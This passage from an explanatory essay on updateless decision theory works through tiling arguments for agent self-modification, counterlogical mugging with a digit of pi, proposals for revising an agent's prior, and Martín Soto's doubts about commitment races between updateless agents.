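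1. Pressing green and forcing green later is worth as much as pressing green, pretending to rewire, and pressing green later anyway. This is fine-grained fairness.
2. No pair is worth more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the agent's best press now, combined with "whichever press belongs to the best pair" later.
4. By action coordination, the later press is also "whichever press looks best alone".
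5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to make that press. Adding the description tells it nothing new.
6. Forcing the later press is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the program alone.

This improves on policy coordination because the agent reaches its conclusion by reasoning about its own decision rule. But the button game is still excluded, because action coordination fails there. With the 20% prior, red looks best on its own, while the best pair is green and green.

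Demski and colleagues also doubt Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and think it nearly violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs probabilities for statements about its own expectations. Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of probabilistic reasoning, but no real computer could run the known framework that handles the self-reference without contradiction.

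### An agent that learns how good its choices are

The researchers use *tiling* to mean that an agent's properties persist because it doesn't want to change them. A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax for agents that don't know every logical consequence of what they know. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. The note is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed it.

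Ed's starting point is sound. Suppose the description is worth at most ε less than the best pair. This gap enters the proof only at step 3, and no later step enlarges it. So the agent prefers modifying itself over staying as it is by at most ε. In the example, ε is $2.

The agent then repeats the problem over many rounds. It tests hypotheses, each with a recommended pair of responses and a predicted payoff, by comparing the predictions with the payoffs it receives. The note argues that the average gap over all rounds shrinks to zero, though the agent may still go wrong occasionally. For example, if the gap were $2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero otherwise, the first 1,024 rounds would include 11 bad ones, and the average gap would be about two cents.

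The note needs more conditions to ensure that errors in choosing the best action also disappear. In one version, the probability of each response to one observation must not depend on the response to the other observation, and one response must be best whatever the agent does elsewhere. A weaker version drops the condition on probabilities but still requires the response the agent actually takes to be best whatever it does elsewhere. The button game satisfies neither version, because green is best only if the other press is green.

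The remaining option is exploration, in which the agent commits to trying every pair infinitely often, but ever more rarely. It never has to modify itself irreversibly, because it can try the lookalike together with the forced response. In a repeated button game, it would eventually press green twice and discover the $10. In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, exploration made a similar argument fail, because an exploring agent doesn't always take the action it values most. Ed avoids this by letting exploration become so rare that it no longer affects the average.

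If the proofs are right, an agent with enough rounds can justify through experience the trust that Demski and colleagues had to assume. According to the note, an agent that acts only once cannot. Nesov's mugging happens once, so an agent that has seen heads has no later rounds to learn what its policy earns on tails.

### A digit of π in place of the coin

An agent that can't work out every consequence of its beliefs is uncertain about mathematics as well as about coins. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski describes a *counterlogical mugging*, in which the predictor uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. With the same amounts as before, the predictor asks for $10 if the digit is 1. If the digit is 0, it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected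 value of $45. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 1.

The calculation of $45 now includes a world in which the digit is 0. After a coin toss, the result that didn't happen is at least consistent, since the coin could have landed tails. But "this digit of π is 0" is false in the same way that "A takes $5" is false when A's code yields 10. A prior consistent with all of mathematics gives the statement probability zero, so an updateless agent with that prior values paying at −$10 and refuses. To pay, the agent needs a prior that treats a false mathematical statement as possible, and a way to work out what would happen if the statement were true. If it used ordinary logic, it could derive any payoff from the false statement about the digit.

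If the digit appears in one marked place in the world's program, one can use substitution again, replacing the part that calculates the digit with 0 and running the rest. But if the predictor also checks the digit by a different formula, somebody has to decide whether to change that result too, as with the separate prediction program in Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty for functional decision theory, a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent following this theory has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output other than its actual one. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and that they flag this as the main open question for their theory.

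The prior is also hard to defend. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, whose early probabilities can be almost anything because trading has not yet corrected them. The agent pays only if its prior gives the digit 0 a probability above 1/11. If that probability happened to be 5%, paying would be worth 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 100 = −$4.50, and the agent would refuse for no good reason.

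Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is useful. They use a biased coin to show that ordinary UDT 1.1 already does this. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses before the real one. In one version, if the coin lands tails, the predictor asks what the agent would have done after heads, given the demonstration it saw. The agent should then estimate the bias from the demonstration and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the probability is 11/12, so the agent refuses. In another version, the predictor averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, and the agent should always pay.

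An updateless agent therefore learns from evidence when the predictor's own reasoning takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same result for mathematics. An agent that calculates for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything new, so it is unclear what should count as its observation.

### The case for revising the prior

Demski's essay gives a reason to doubt that an agent should keep its prior forever, even with an ordinary coin. In its example, the predictor asks for $100 every week, always referring to the same toss. Had the coin landed the other way, a paying agent would have received $10,000 every week. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 per week, so an updateless agent pays as long as the predictor keeps asking. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish for still paying by the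 hundredth week.

Several readers did not, and were content to keep paying. Demski later thought that the example persuades only those who already share the intuition, and preferred another, *Lizard World*. In it, an agent lives on Earth, but its prior gave a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If the reward exceeds what the policy of paying would earn on Earth, the agent refuses every mugging on Earth. No amount of evidence that it is on Earth changes this, whereas an updateful agent could use that evidence to disregard the lizard world.

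Agents need broad priors to learn which world they are in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds. A reader objected that for every world that rewards some behaviour, there may be another that punishes it, so the effects could cancel. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything cancels.

One remedy is *Eventual Learning*. At time t, the agent uses UDT with the prior it would have had after updating on its first f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit but may lag far behind t. With a lag of 20 weeks, the agent pays the weekly predictor for about 20 weeks and then treats the toss as settled. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because it would never have updated on the latest toss yet. Demski offers this rule mainly to show how plain updatelessness can conflict with learning, and doesn't claim that rationality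 requires it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* allows the agent to revise its prior. The argument for it is that we don't know which prior is right. Suppose people have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, and an AI could find out which is correct. If acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one, people would want the AI to update on what it finds. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

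Slepnev asked in the comments why this needs a new theory, because an updateless agent can adopt the policy "find out, then act accordingly". Demski agreed that it often can. Suppose an agent thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what matters. Rainbows are worth 100 if they matter, and puppies are worth 90 if they matter. Making whichever turns out to matter is worth (100 + 90)/2 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 100/2 = 50, so the agent investigates.

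But the hypotheses may also concern what happens in each other's worlds. Suppose that if rainbows matter, rainbows in the puppy world count fully too, and likewise for puppies. Making whichever matters is still worth 95, because it produces rainbows only in the rainbow world and puppies only in the puppy world. Always making rainbows is now worth (200 + 0)/2 = 100, because the rainbows in both worlds count under the rainbow hypothesis. The updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after discovering that puppies matter. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and finds them hard to exclude from a broad prior.

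The obvious objection to revising the prior is that an agent that expects to update has a reason to constrain its later choices now. When Demski wrote the essay, nobody had published a proof that updateless agents avoid this problem. The 2025 theorems prove that they do, but only if they judge everything by a prior they accept. An agent that suspects its prior is foolish may still want to change it.

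### Soto's doubts about a general solution

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, doubts that any such compromise avoids the conflict. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that learning a digit of π helps an agent wherever the digit is useful, but by acting on it the agent loses the benefit of a policy that suits both possible values. The same conflict exists for every other piece of information.

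An updateless agent's prior matters most when it deals with other agents. In the game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other goes straight, and an opponent who knows this will go straight. So each driver gains by committing to go straight before learning anything about the other. If both commit, they crash. Soto worries that updateless agents could make such commitments very early, from priors they had barely thought about.

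Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent can take in any information and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so knowledge can't hurt it. Soto accepted this description but thought the problem remained. The agent must still decide from its prior which information its actions may depend on, and agents with different priors may decide in ways that lead to a crash. A prior can include the thought that it is missing something, but in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a contributor argues that the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

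Another reader suggested that an agent should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay in the coin mugging and refuse in the π version. It would not need to imagine false mathematics and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader was willing to lose money in counterlogical muggings, which seemed likely to be rare. Soto answered that philosophers have found no sharp boundary between mathematical and empirical knowledge, and that other agents might not give up the advantages of ignoring some calculations.

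Demski thinks a compromise is possible when an offer is repeated, since an agent can pay some of the time and gain something in either world. Soto replied that this splits up the decisions without resolving the conflict in any one of them. In a one-time mugging, the agent either lets the result of the coin toss affect its answer or does not.
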